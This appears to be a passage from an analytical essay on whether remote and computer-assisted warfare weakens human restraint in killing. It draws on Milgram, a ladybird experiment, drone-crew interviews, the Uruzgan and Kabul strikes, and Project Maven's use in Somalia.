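Commanders might not even need the keys to order a massacre, because they do not have to call the victims civilians. At My Lai, officers had told the soldiers to expect only the enemy. If a governor relies on the commander to identify the enemy, such an order passes every check on prohibited targets. The soldiers who refused could see that the villagers were unarmed. To provide the same safeguard, a machine would have to recognise civilians regardless of what its commanders told it, and the commanders would have to be unable to overrule it. Engineers may one day be able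 to build such a machine, but it is not clear that armies would buy it.

The protection that human refusal provides now is hard to estimate, because most refusals go unrecorded. Heller infers from the number of civilians whom soldiers deliberately murder that soldiers are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them. Obedience is clearly common, but that inference doesn't follow without a count of refusals.

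Still, Milgram's volunteers rarely obeyed to the end once two fellow teachers had refused. A soldier who refuses can therefore change what the others do, and a leader who wants to kill thousands of people needs many others to obey. Human Rights Watch had this in mind when it warned about dictators, because autonomous weapons would reduce the number of people they need. Losing the chance of refusal may do little harm in an army whose leaders want to follow the law, and a locked rule could save some of the civilians whom frightened or vengeful soldiers would have killed. The harm could be very large under leaders who intend to break the law.

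## Willingness to kill by remote control, 2001 to 2020

The crew of an armed drone can refuse to fire, as some of the soldiers at My Lai did. But they often sit thousands of miles from the people they kill, in no danger themselves, and see them only on a screen. The United States began firing missiles from Predator drones in 2001, and critics have argued since then that crews will find killing easier under these conditions. Some describe a "PlayStation mentality", in which operators see blips instead of human beings. If the critics are right, remote control makes crews more willing to fire, whether or not it gives them a better view of the target.

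### Ladybirds in a grinder

In 2017, the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues at California State University, Northridge, tested people's willingness to kill by remote control using ladybirds, which they chose because many people find them cute or lucky. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, 317 students first watched a research assistant show how a conveyor belt carried ladybirds into a grinder. Each student then received ten ladybirds in clear plastic capsules and was told to kill at least two, to test the machine properly, and as many more as they liked. The grinder was fake, and no ladybirds died.

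Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others worked from a different room and saw and heard it over a video link. The researchers told half of the remote students that the machine was in the same building and the other half that it was on the far side of the country. (CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), the university's own account, gives the two supposed locations as California and Virginia.)

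The remote students killed more ladybirds than those in the room. Remote students who thought the machine was far away did not kill significantly more than those who thought it was near.

This points to mediation more than distance. Both remote groups had the same video link and differed only in how far away they thought the ladybirds were. If distance itself made killing easier, the group with the faraway machine should have killed more. Milgram's experiments couldn't separate the two effects, because moving the learner out of the room changed both how far away he was and how much of him the teacher could see. Nagel and Waldmann similarly found, in the five experiments of *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, that distance alone did not change how obliged people felt to help a stranger. Distance tends to look important because people usually learn about distant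 suffering less directly.

The evidence that distance has no effect is weaker than the evidence that working remotely does. Each remote group had about 100 students or fewer, and a comparison of that size would miss a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation more often than not. The experiment also had no group that sat beside the machine but watched it on a screen, so it can't show whether the effect came from the screen or from being out of the room.

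Neither Pacific Standard nor the university gives the average number of ladybirds killed or any other measure of the size of the effect, so the effect could have been small. With 317 students, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation between the room and the video link would be statistically significant. If the students' totals were spread evenly between two and ten, that would be roughly six tenths of a ladybird. The real gap may have been much larger.

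Killing ladybirds is also very different from killing people. All the students were told to kill two, so the experiment measured how long they continued, not whether they would start. Continuing may be easier than starting. Macmillan's *Does Killing Beget Killing?* describes an earlier experiment with a modified coffee grinder, in which participants who killed five bugs at first went on to kill even more later. Rutchick's students who killed more also reported fewer negative emotions, according to CSUN Today. Killing may have dulled their feelings, or students who cared less to begin with may have killed more.

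A ladybird can't look back at the person about to kill it, and nobody else dies if a student spares it, whereas a drone crew may be firing to protect soldiers under attack. People are presumably far more reluctant to kill a person than an insect, so a screen has more reluctance to weaken, but more might also remain. The direction of the result may therefore well carry over to people, but its size almost certainly doesn't. The result also concerns only the threshold for killing, not discrimination between targets, because no ladybird was a wrong target.

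The students who did not use a screen sat two feet away. But an air force that gives up its drones will mostly send jets instead, and a jet pilot may see much less of the target than a drone crew does.

### What drone crews see

Peter Lee argues in *The Distance Paradox* that drones reversed a twentieth-century trend in which aircrew moved further from their targets and saw less of them. The crews of the Reaper, a larger successor to the Predator, are further away than any before them, but Lee thinks their view at full zoom is not much different from that of a First World War pilot firing from 100 yards. Lee, an academic at the University of Portsmouth, carried out 90 interviews in Britain's Reaper community between 2016 and 2018.

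One pilot who used to fly fast jets said that a drone crew may watch a man for weeks and learn when he eats and how he plays with his children. After the strike, the crew keeps watching and sees his wife and children when someone brings them the body. A conventional aircraft often doesn't have the fuel to stay that long.

People can be less reluctant to kill through a screen than in the same room, but more reluctant than when flying a bomber. Several American drone crew members have made the comparison with bombers themselves. One said he had felt "a lot more disconnected" in his old aircraft.

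He was speaking to Campo, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown both F-16s and drones. Around 2014 Campo interviewed 111 Predator and Reaper crew members who had killed people. About half were pilots, who have the crew's final say over whether to fire. The rest were sensor operators, who guide the missile to the target.

| What crew members reported | Number | Share of 111 |
|---|---|---|
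| Shaking, sweating or similar nerves around their first strike | 108 | 97% |
| A significant emotional reaction to their first kill | 82 | 74% |
| A positive reaction, such as pride or excitement | 63 | 57% |
| A negative reaction, such as sadness or anger | 36 | 32% |
| A negative reaction lasting more than 48 hours | 10 | 9% |
| Avoiding a strike so as not to kill | 4 | 4% |
| Aversion to killing, but carrying on out of duty | 4 | 4% |
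| Wishing they could shoot more | 1 | 1% |

The positive and negative rows overlap because 22% of those who reported an emotional reaction to their first kill felt both positive and negative emotions, typically satisfaction that the mission had succeeded and unhappiness at having taken a life. They make up about one in six of everyone Campo interviewed.

All 111 rejected the idea that the work was a video game. The nerves are better evidence than this denial, because it is easier to claim to take killing seriously than to invent shaking hands. Lee also saw the nerves firsthand. In 2016 he sat behind a British sensor operator who was guiding a missile onto an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike. The man held his breath for the half-minute of flight, then exclaimed that his heart was beating out of his chest. But the nerves don't necessarily show reluctance to kill. Lee connects them with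 the fear of hitting the wrong people and with knowing that senior officers are watching live, and everyone in Campo's table had gone on to kill.

### How many hold back

The four people who avoided a strike are the most direct evidence of restraint. Two told their squadron's leaders, and the other two rearranged the flying schedule so that nobody would know why. Grossman had written that he could not find a single person who refused to kill from the greatest distance on his curve, so even four cases contradict him. Lee met two more people who had reached a point where they could no longer kill an enemy fighter, even when the strike was lawful and authorised. One of them, whom he calls Jake, had two men on his screen and a weapon that could hit only one of them. He asked himself, "Do I have the right to make that decision?" Jake had no doubt about who the men were, so this was a clear case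 of restraint, and it came from what he saw through a camera.

Allowing for chance, four in 111 is compatible with a true share of anywhere between about 1% and 9%. A bigger problem is that Campo interviewed only people who had killed, which excluded anyone who had always managed to avoid it. In three of the squadrons he visited, between 42% and 64% of the pilots had ever fired a weapon in combat. Most of the others had probably just never received the order, but some may have deliberately avoided receiving it.

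Others had left. The commander responsible for training the Air Force's drone crews told new trainees that they were going to kill people and gave them a chance to opt out. A psychologist at Creech Air Force Base, where many of the crews work, told Campo that at least ten people had come off flying duties in four years because they were averse to killing. For all these reasons, 4% is probably too low for drone crews in general. But that is the share of people who ever avoided a strike. The share of strikes avoided could be much smaller, and Campo withheld the number of strikes for security reasons.

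Campo had recently commanded a squadron at the Air Force's weapons school when he asked airmen whether they had dodged a mission. The interviews were anonymous and he took notes by hand, but two of the four had already hidden the truth from their own commanders, and others may have hidden it from him. He was also a sympathetic listener for anyone who wanted to complain about the video-game comparison, and many did, some angrily. His rank and experience therefore probably made restraint look rarer than it was and the crews look more serious about their work. But an outsider would have struggled to get access to 13 squadrons.

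Some crews also put pressure on colleagues who hold back. One man told Campo that he finished a mission with a pilot who had announced at the start that he was "not a shooter", then refused ever to fly with him again because he thought such people put troops on the ground at risk. Another said, "Striking is street cred, whether you admit publicly or not." Milgram's volunteers found it easier to stop when others refused, and a squadron with this attitude would presumably make refusing harder.

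Whether people are held responsible for a death may affect their willingness to kill more than whether they see it on a screen. One pilot described having to tell young intelligence staff to calm down because they were so excited by the killing. They were watching the same video as the crew, usually on a bigger screen, but nobody would hold them responsible for the death. This fits Milgram's finding that people went along much more readily when someone else gave the shocks. However, it is one person's account, and Campo also heard of intelligence staff who were badly distressed.

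### A second look

Campo asked some of the crew members whether they had ever come close to firing and stopped. Twenty-two, more than a third of those he asked, described having orders to carry out a strike when something "did not feel right" about the target or the area around it. They held off, looked into it and recommended or demanded something other than an immediate strike. All 22 believed they had prevented unintended deaths.

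These cases are more informative than the feelings people reported after a kill because they concern what someone did beforehand. They also show how reluctance can improve discrimination, since a crew that waits gets more evidence. These crews could wait without endangering themselves, which is the advantage Arkin claimed for robots.

Still, nobody checked whether the crews were right. People are likely to remember the doubts that made them look good, and a doubt that stopped a lawful strike would feel much the same to the crew as a justified one. The count also leaves out the times when crews should have doubted and didn't, and drone strikes have killed many people by mistake.

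Procedure also holds crews back. Lee reports that a British pilot may fire only once for every five or six times he starts seeking permission or is called in for a possible strike. Civilians nearby are one common reason for stopping. Some crew members found cancelled strikes harder than completed ones. One told Lee that adrenaline rises and then subsides when a strike goes ahead, but when it doesn't, you have to leave someone alive who may go on to kill people. A crew can therefore feel pressure to fire even though the crew itself is in no danger.

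Campo found no measurable difference between crews' reactions to strikes they had made with standard-definition video and with high-definition video, although some noticed more gore in high definition. This doesn't support the idea that better cameras increase restraint by showing crews more of the person they are killing. Tracking a target for a long time also made no measurable difference to their reactions. Everyone he asked denied having formed a personal connection with a target.

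This fits poorly with Lee's emphasis on intimacy. But the older cameras already showed people clearly, so the upgrade was small compared with the difference between a bomber's view and a drone's video. Campo also measured how people felt after killing. To learn whether a sharper picture makes crews hold fire, he would have needed to know how often they declined to shoot with each camera.

### Distress afterwards

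Journalists and officers often cite the mental health of drone crews as evidence that remote killing is not easy. *Psychological Dimensions of Drone Warfare* (Hijazi, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the research for a task force of American psychologists. In Air Force surveys, about 20% of drone operators had clinically significant distress, compared with 11% of airmen in non-combat jobs. Between 4% and 5% reported symptoms that would meet the criteria for PTSD, compared with 2% of the non-combat airmen and 4% to 18% of soldiers returning from combat. Medical records gave a rate of only 1%, perhaps because many people with symptoms never see a doctor about them.

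The fairest comparison for drone pilots is with other pilots. A 2013 study of military health records found that drone pilots had mental health problems at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan. About one in 12 drone pilots had received a first diagnosis of a mental health problem.

The work is hard on people, but killing may not be the main reason. When the Air Force asked operators what caused them the most stress, they named long hours, changing shifts, too few staff, boredom and the difficulty of combining the job with family life. Combat was not among their main answers. Campo objects that several of these surveys grouped crews with intelligence staff, and people who had killed with people who had never fired a weapon. Grouping them could easily have hidden a strong reaction among the minority who had killed, which is a good reason not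 to conclude that killing has little effect.

Even where killing does cause the distress, it doesn't prove that the person was reluctant beforehand. The 36 people in Campo's study who felt bad about their first kill had all carried it out. Several of his other results also suggest that distress depends on things that had no part in the decision to fire:

- In squadrons where people commonly socialised after a strike, 15% reported a negative emotional reaction to their first kill, compared with 36% in other squadrons. An evening with colleagues can't have affected a decision that the crew had already made.
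- The odds of a negative reaction were about seven times as high after a strike that killed or nearly killed someone the crew had not meant to hit as after a first strike. A crew often learns of such a death only after firing.
- Sensor operators reported more negative reactions than pilots on 14 of 15 measures, although the pilot makes the crew's final decision to fire. Only one of these differences was statistically significant.

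Some distress could make people quicker to shoot. The odds of a negative reaction were three times as high when friendly troops were in danger as for a first strike. One man broke down while telling Campo about a mission two years earlier, when friendly troops had died as his drone circled overhead. Someone with that memory might well fire sooner the next time, though a person troubled by a child's death might wait longer. To learn how distress affects decisions to fire, researchers would have to follow the same crews over time and record every chance they had to fire and what they did.

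A lack of distress is equally weak evidence of indifference. One pilot told Campo that he took "no pain and no pride" in his three strikes, but he had thought hard about whether killing those people was right. An experienced British crew member told Lee that he felt "absolutely cold" during strikes and that his heart rate barely moved. He also said that he followed the rules of engagement. Such calm may be preferable to agitation when a decision requires judgment.

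### Those who order the strikes

Crews usually fire because someone else has asked them to. Hijazi and colleagues therefore suggest that the crews' safety may affect politicians more than the crews themselves, since politicians might order the use of force more often. Heyns and Heller feared the same effect from autonomous weapons.

Researchers have looked for this effect mainly in public opinion, because they assume leaders hesitate to start wars that voters will dislike. In a survey experiment, they give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare how many people in each group approve. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke used this method to compare drone attacks with attacks that put soldiers at risk, and found more support for drone attacks, as other researchers had. Removing the danger to one's own side seemed to make the public more willing to use force.

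This design has a problem that *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) describes in general terms. Changing one detail of a story can change what readers assume about the rest. Someone who reads that the president has chosen drones may infer that the area is too dangerous for soldiers, and perhaps that the enemy is a more serious threat, while someone who reads about ground troops may imagine a quite different conflict. If the first reader is more supportive, the reason could be the imagined enemy rather than the soldiers' safety.

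*The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020), which Walsh wrote with Jared McDonald, reports three new experiments based on the earlier design. This time participants read that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops. Because the weather was unrelated to the enemy, both groups should have had the same conflict in mind. The two groups no longer differed in their support for the attack.

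This result seriously weakens the earlier finding, particularly because one of the original researchers helped produce it. It suggests that Americans who back drone strikes are not simply responding to the absence of risk to troops. Three experiments could still have missed a small effect. The weather in the experiments also removes a feature of real wars, in which governments often choose drones because soldiers would be in danger. A real announcement of a drone strike might therefore still win more support than one of a ground raid, even if the safety of the troops is not what persuades people.

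A bigger limitation of both the old and new experiments is that participants judge an attack that somebody has already proposed or decided on. If drones make force more common, much of the effect could come earlier, when officials decide which attacks are worth considering. An official may rule out a raid because soldiers might be killed or captured, and the public would never get to judge it.

The American drone campaign in Pakistan is probably the best example. By the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count, which Hijazi and colleagues cite, drone strikes killed between 2,562 and 3,325 people there from 2004 to 2012. The United States was not at war with Pakistan, and it probably would not have sent soldiers or crewed bombers nearly as often. But drones could also watch one place for days, so crew safety was not their only advantage. To tell how much each advantage mattered, historians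 would need to know which attacks officials rejected because Americans might have died, and governments seldom publish that.

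## Mistakes made from a safe distance, 2009 to 2021

Even if drones make governments more willing to attack, they could save civilians by making each attack more accurate. President Barack Obama argued this in May 2013, when he called conventional air power "far less precise than drones" and likely to cause more civilian casualties.

The argument starts with the crew's safety: because they are not in danger, they can wait until they are sure. They can also watch for hours. The commander of an American drone wing boasted, "Time is not our enemy. We own time." Because many people see the same video, one can catch another's mistake. A drone operator told Coffee or Die Magazine that "multiple eyes" had been on every engagement the operator took part in.

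Waiting should raise the threshold for firing, and extra looks should raise sensitivity. If errors are unrelated from one look to the next, d′ grows with the square root of the number of looks, so four looks would double the d′ of the invented crew in the worked example from 1.81 to 3.62. But people who watch the same blurred video after hearing the same warning will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four looks raise d′ only to about 2.29, and it can't exceed 2.56 however many looks the crew takes.

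### Lewis's comparison

Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses who advised the US military, used classified records of air strikes and civilian casualties to compare drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Ackerman (2013) reported in the Guardian that Lewis found a drone strike was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a crewed aircraft. Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* quotes Lewis's summary, in which he adds that the number of casualties per incident was about the same for both.

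Lewis published the finding with Sarah Holewinski, who ran the Center for Civilians in Conflict. They attributed it largely to training. Jet pilots had received clear instructions and practice in protecting civilians, and drone crews had received less. If they are right, distance itself may have had little to do with the gap, and better training could narrow it.

Outsiders can't check this because only the study's executive summary is public, as Just Security points out. The summary doesn't show whether the two kinds of aircraft had similar missions. A jet may bomb someone shooting at troops from an otherwise empty ridge, while a drone may strike a man in a village. The numbers may also be small. Drones released only 278 of the 5,102 bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used in Afghanistan in 2010, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, so a few bad strikes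 could have changed the ratio a lot. Drones also often stay to film the aftermath when a jet has to leave, so the military may have noticed more of the civilians that drones hit.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, later estimated that drone strikes were roughly thirty times more likely to kill a civilian than strikes by crewed aircraft. This comparison is weaker than Lewis's because its figures for crewed aircraft came from several wars and from sources that count deaths differently. Neither ratio proves that drones are inherently less accurate, but Lewis's makes it hard to believe that they were far more accurate in practice, at least in that year.

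### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, helicopters landed a 12-man US Special Forces team and about 50 Afghan police and soldiers near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a bomb factory. Interpreters soon overheard Taliban radio messages calling fighters together, and an American gunship spotted vehicles a few miles away. A Predator crew in Nevada followed the vehicles for more than three and a half hours before two helicopters attacked them. The three vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians, and the attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

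The officer who ordered the attack was on the ground in Khod and had no video, so he depended on what the Predator's pilot told the air controller beside him. Major General Timothy McHale investigated the attack, and the geographer Derek Gregory used McHale's file to reconstruct the night in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) and *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

| What people saw | How the crew or the troops read it | A harmless reading |
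|---|---|---|
| Vehicles heading towards Khod in the dark | "Tactical movement" | People on a journey |
| Only three definite sightings of weapons | The men were hiding the rest | Few of them had guns, which are common there anyway |
| Men keeping watch at stops | A Taliban commander's bodyguards | Travellers afraid of the Taliban |
| Children beside one vehicle | Teenagers, who could fight | Children |
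| A scuffle in the back of the pickup | "Potential use of human shields" | People squeezing into a full truck |
| Prayer at dawn | Something the Taliban do | Something devout Muslims do |
| A turn away from Khod after jets flew over | An attempt to attack from the side | Leaving the area |

Hours of watching helped less than one might expect because the camera had a narrow view and the crew mostly kept it on the lead pickup, whose passengers were all male. The women and children were in the other two vehicles. The picture was also infrared for much of the time, showing little more than warm shapes.

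The crew also wanted to find a target. "I was hoping we could make out a rifle," the pilot said after one doubtful sighting. When video analysts in Florida reported a child, he asked why they were so quick to call children and so slow to call rifles. He relayed a report of two children as "two possible children". Extra evidence can't improve discrimination much if people accept only the evidence that fits what they want to find.

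Several people did object or could have done:

- **The analysts in Florida** wrote that the vehicles were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking", blue meaning friendly. The Predator crew brushed this aside and never passed it on, and the analysts had no direct line to the troops. Their leader was a civilian contractor, which surprised McHale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011).
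- **The night officer at the team's headquarters in Kandahar** had been in the job for three weeks. He watched the video, acknowledged the reports and let his superiors sleep.
- **A military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan**, reached the Kandahar operations room shortly after 8 a.m. and asked how far the vehicles were from the troops. A colleague measured 12.8 kilometres on a map. Cowan advised that there were not enough grounds for a strike.

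On Cowan's advice, the officers in Kandahar agreed to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, but the commander in Khod did not know this. His team had probably switched off its satellite link to save batteries. Reaching him meant texting the drone crew, who would have to radio the controller to have the commander turn on a phone. The commander insisted that he had reported his plan to attack, but McHale's team found no record of the report. An officer in Kandahar insisted that he would have stopped the attack if he had heard about the plan.

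The helicopter crews believed they were flying to a battle because staff had passed along the commander's precautionary request for aircraft as a call from troops already under fire. After their first salvo, the crews saw brightly coloured clothing, a strong sign that women were present, and stopped shooting, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. They recognised in moments what the Predator crew had missed all night, although by then they could also see people fleeing.

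McHale found that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was harmless. He also faulted the command posts, and McChrystal reprimanded four officers.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American troops and at least 170 Afghans. In the following days, intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. On the morning of 29 August, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts linked to the local branch of Islamic State. As many as six Reaper drones had been watching the compound. American forces followed the car for eight hours before a drone destroyed it in a courtyard.

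The Department of the Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) confirms that the missile killed three men and seven children, all civilians. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer who worked for an American aid group. In *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, Khan (2023) used 66 partly censored pages of the first military inquiry to show how analysts interpreted what Ahmadi did that day. Her newspaper, the New York Times, was among those that worked out what he had really been doing.

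| What analysts saw | How they read it | What it probably was |
|---|---|---|
| A stop at the suspect compound | A link to the plot | A visit to his boss's home to collect a laptop |
| Men loading containers carefully into the boot | Explosives | Water for his family |
| A winding route with many stops | An attempt to avoid surveillance | Driving colleagues to and from work |
| A man shutting the gate behind the car | A fellow plotter | A relative at the family home |
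| A large fireball after the missile hit | Proof of a bomb in the car | A gas tank |

Corollas are the most common cars in Afghanistan, and the clues that followed were about as ordinary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts first gave this car a 10% chance of being the one in the reports. If they then saw four independent clues and judged each to be twice as likely with an attacker as with anyone else, their estimate would rise to 64%. If innocent drivers produced the same clues just as often as attackers, the estimate should have stayed at 10%, however long the analysts watched.

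Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, called this problem confirmation bias, which is closely related to the scenario fulfilment that experts suspected aboard the Vincennes. He told reporters that one could read the intelligence as evidence against the car "but you can also interpret it as benign" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). He nevertheless called the strike an honest mistake and found no violation of the law of war. His sympathy seems partly fair, because the danger was real. Rockets hit the airport area the next day, and Times journalists found that they had come from a white Toyota.

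It is harder to excuse how little anyone tested the theory. The strike team didn't know that one of Ahmadi's stops was an American aid group's office, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. Someone with a list of such offices could have raised a doubt hours earlier. The procedures Said recommended were meant to make people ask what else they might be looking at, which suggests nobody had that job.

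Officials also had late chances to call off the strike. New intelligence indicated that the expected attack had slipped to the next day, but officials worried about losing the car. A child was visible on the military's video two minutes before launch, though Said thought the child was very easy to miss. CIA analysts watching through a separate drone saw children moments before impact, but they were not sitting with the strike team and their warning didn't get through in time.

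General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed the responsible command, said that "this was not a rushed strike". He said in the same briefing that his forces had lacked the time to study the target's habits as they would before a planned strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Both statements are defensible, because eight hours was a long time to watch the car but left little time to find out who owned it, and nobody in the strike cell could ask in person.

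Three days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous". Within about three hours of the attack, analysts had concluded that it had killed at least three children. The Pentagon admitted that all the dead were civilians only after a Times investigation that drew on local cameras and more than a dozen witnesses. Few strikes in remote valleys get this kind of scrutiny, so official counts of mistaken strikes are probably too low.

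### Tighter rules

In July 2009, McChrystal ordered his forces in Afghanistan to limit air strikes on homes and other places where they were likely to kill civilians. The United Nations mission there counted 552 civilian deaths from air attacks in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010. Coalition forces released more bombs and missiles in 2010 (5,102) than in 2009 (4,163), so civilian deaths per hundred weapons fell from about nine to about three.

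Some of this could be luck. Strikes in Farah province in May 2009 and near Kunduz that September each killed dozens of civilians, and a year without such a strike looks much better. But the fall is large, and it began from a full year before the order. Crewed aircraft released about 95% of the weapons, so most of the improvement probably came from them. This fits Lewis's view that instructions and training matter more than whether the pilot is in the aircraft.

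*Double Standards* (2021) supports the same conclusion for drones. In Pakistan, the Obama administration began requiring "near certainty" that a strike would not harm civilians, well before it announced the policy in 2013. The paper finds that civilian casualties then fell dramatically. The crews were as far away as before, but officials had raised the threshold. The Kabul strike team, acting in defence of troops, needed only "reasonable certainty".

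The casualty counts don't show how many real targets escaped because of the tighter rules. People also find ways around rules. At Kunduz, the commander kept aircraft overhead by reporting troops in contact with the enemy, although he had no forces near the fuel tankers he wanted to bomb, which were 8 to 10 kilometres from his position. In Uruzgan, the air controller told pilots, "we are trying to work on justification". *Compliance trap* (Holder, 2022) uses that strike to question whether better compliance with the law would by itself protect civilians. The controller's remark is good evidence for this doubt, because he was treating the rules as a list of things he had to find to justify a strike.

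The protection for houses even gave officers in Uruzgan a reason to hurry. Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit, who commanded from Kandahar, didn't want to wait to see where the vehicles went, because they might reach a compound where he could no longer stop them. In Kabul, the strike team fired when the car was parked behind high walls, partly to spare people in the street, but there was a family inside the walls.

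### Fear for other people

Neither strike is a clean test of what people do when they are safe, because people in danger had a large part in both decisions. In Uruzgan, the man who gave the order thought the Taliban were about to surround him. In Kabul, the leaders whose judgment McKenzie defended included commanders at the airport, who were expecting another bomb. People in no danger did supply much of the interpretation in both cases.

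People who were in no danger themselves were still afraid for the troops. McHale's team asked the Predator pilot about the claim that the vehicles were circling round to attack. He called it "the most conservative call", because it kept "our guys on the ground safe". One of the investigators, a former brigade commander, took "conservative" to mean not firing. The pilot worried more about missing an attacker than about killing a civilian, as frightened soldiers tend to, so his threshold for seeing a threat was low. Arkin's robot would have the same problem if its programmers made protecting nearby soldiers outweigh almost everything else.

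Fear doesn't explain everyone's haste. Colonel Gus Benton, Petit's superior, walked into his operations room at Bagram that morning and asked, "Have we dropped?" When his deputy praised the ground commander for waiting, Benton swore and left the room. He then telephoned Petit to press for a strike. He believed that the vehicles were getting closer to the troops, but he hadn't looked at a map. The vehicles had been about 5.5 kilometres from the troops when the gunship found them and were 15 kilometres away when the helicopters fired.

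Safety gives people time for a second look, and the 22 crew members who told Campo they had held off from a strike may have used that time well. Investigators study the failures, so nobody knows how often the extra time prevents a mistake. But the Uruzgan and Kabul crews had hours to reconsider, and they spent much of that time collecting reasons to fire.

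## Computer-generated targets in Somalia, Gaza and Iran, 2017 to 2026

The analysts in Uruzgan and Kabul spent hours on one convoy or one car. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve, which lets a military work through far more possible targets than its analysts could find by watching video. The United States began using such software in its wars in December 2017, Israel used at least two systems in Gaza after October 2023, and in 2026 the United States used one for almost all of its strikes on Iran. People still approved the strikes in all three campaigns, but they did not always have the time or information to reject them.

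### From sensor data to a target list

The American system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trains software on images from drones and other sensors. Google, its first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir, an American data company, replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, describes the project's two main results as computer vision, software that recognises objects in pictures, and the Maven Smart System, which combines drone, radar, satellite and written intelligence on one screen.

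Systems differ, but a target typically goes through five steps.

| Step | What happens now | What used to slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Software combines video, radar, satellite images and reports | Staff had to request material from whoever held it |
| Detection | Software marks objects such as vehicles | Someone had to watch the video and notice them |
| Scoring | Software rates how closely an object, building or person resembles a target | Analysts had to build a case from the evidence |
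| Cut-off | Everything above a chosen score goes on a list | A small staff could build only a few cases at a time |
| Approval | An officer accepts or rejects each entry | The officer could question the people who had built the case |

Better sensors and scoring raise sensitivity, while a lower cut-off lowers the threshold and lengthens the list. Speeding up the whole process changes neither sensitivity nor the threshold, but it increases the number of decisions. A target can also skip some steps. For example, a building may go onto the list because an old database lists it as a military site, even though no person or system has looked at it recently.

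Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Many of those 2,000 probably just moved information around, and losing that work is not a concern. But a larger staff includes more people who might notice a problem, as the military lawyer did during the Uruzgan operation.

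Maven was still unreliable at recognising objects two years before the Iran war. Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, and repeated by Air Force Times, showed that it identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, this fell below 30%. The software has probably improved a great deal since then. The percentages also don't show whether the errors endangered civilians or let military vehicles escape, so they can't be used to calculate sensitivity or a threshold. They measure only object recognition, and a program that recognises every truck may still have no information about who is inside.

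### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle, an airfield where American special forces were stationed. The United States had already been carrying out covert raids and drone strikes in the country for over a decade, mainly against the Islamist group al-Shabaab. Airwars had records of alleged American strikes since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven with the two years after. The Intercept also published the investigation, as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives its figures.

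| Period | Alleged US strikes | Civilians killed, at least | Deaths per strike | Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before Maven | 64 | 25 | 0.39 | About 1 in 7 |
| Two years after | 153 | 79 | 0.52 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths came from the higher rate. Applying the later rate to the additional strikes instead attributes 46 deaths to the number of strikes and 8 to the rate.

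Even the worsening of the rate may be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and slightly more than one in five of 153 is about 32. If the risk to civilians from each strike had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would turn up roughly a quarter of the time. The rise in the number of strikes is far too big to be due to chance.

The rules for strikes in Somalia also changed. Shortly before the military introduced Maven, President Donald Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, which removed a good deal of human friction independently of the software. The near-certainty requirement seems to have protected civilians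 in Pakistan, so relaxing it in Somalia probably made a difference.

The looser rules could explain both the extra strikes and any worsening of the rate. Maven could also have contributed to both, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks on them. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, under the same rules. The Intercept admits that this is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

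It is also unclear how much the early software could have influenced anyone. Katrina Manson, the journalist who wrote *Project Maven* (2026), found that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, because the developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of Somali drone video. But operators may have largely ignored a program that was wrong most of the time. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. This suggests the military was testing unreliable software where mistakes would attract the least attention, which is troubling whether or not the software caused any deaths.

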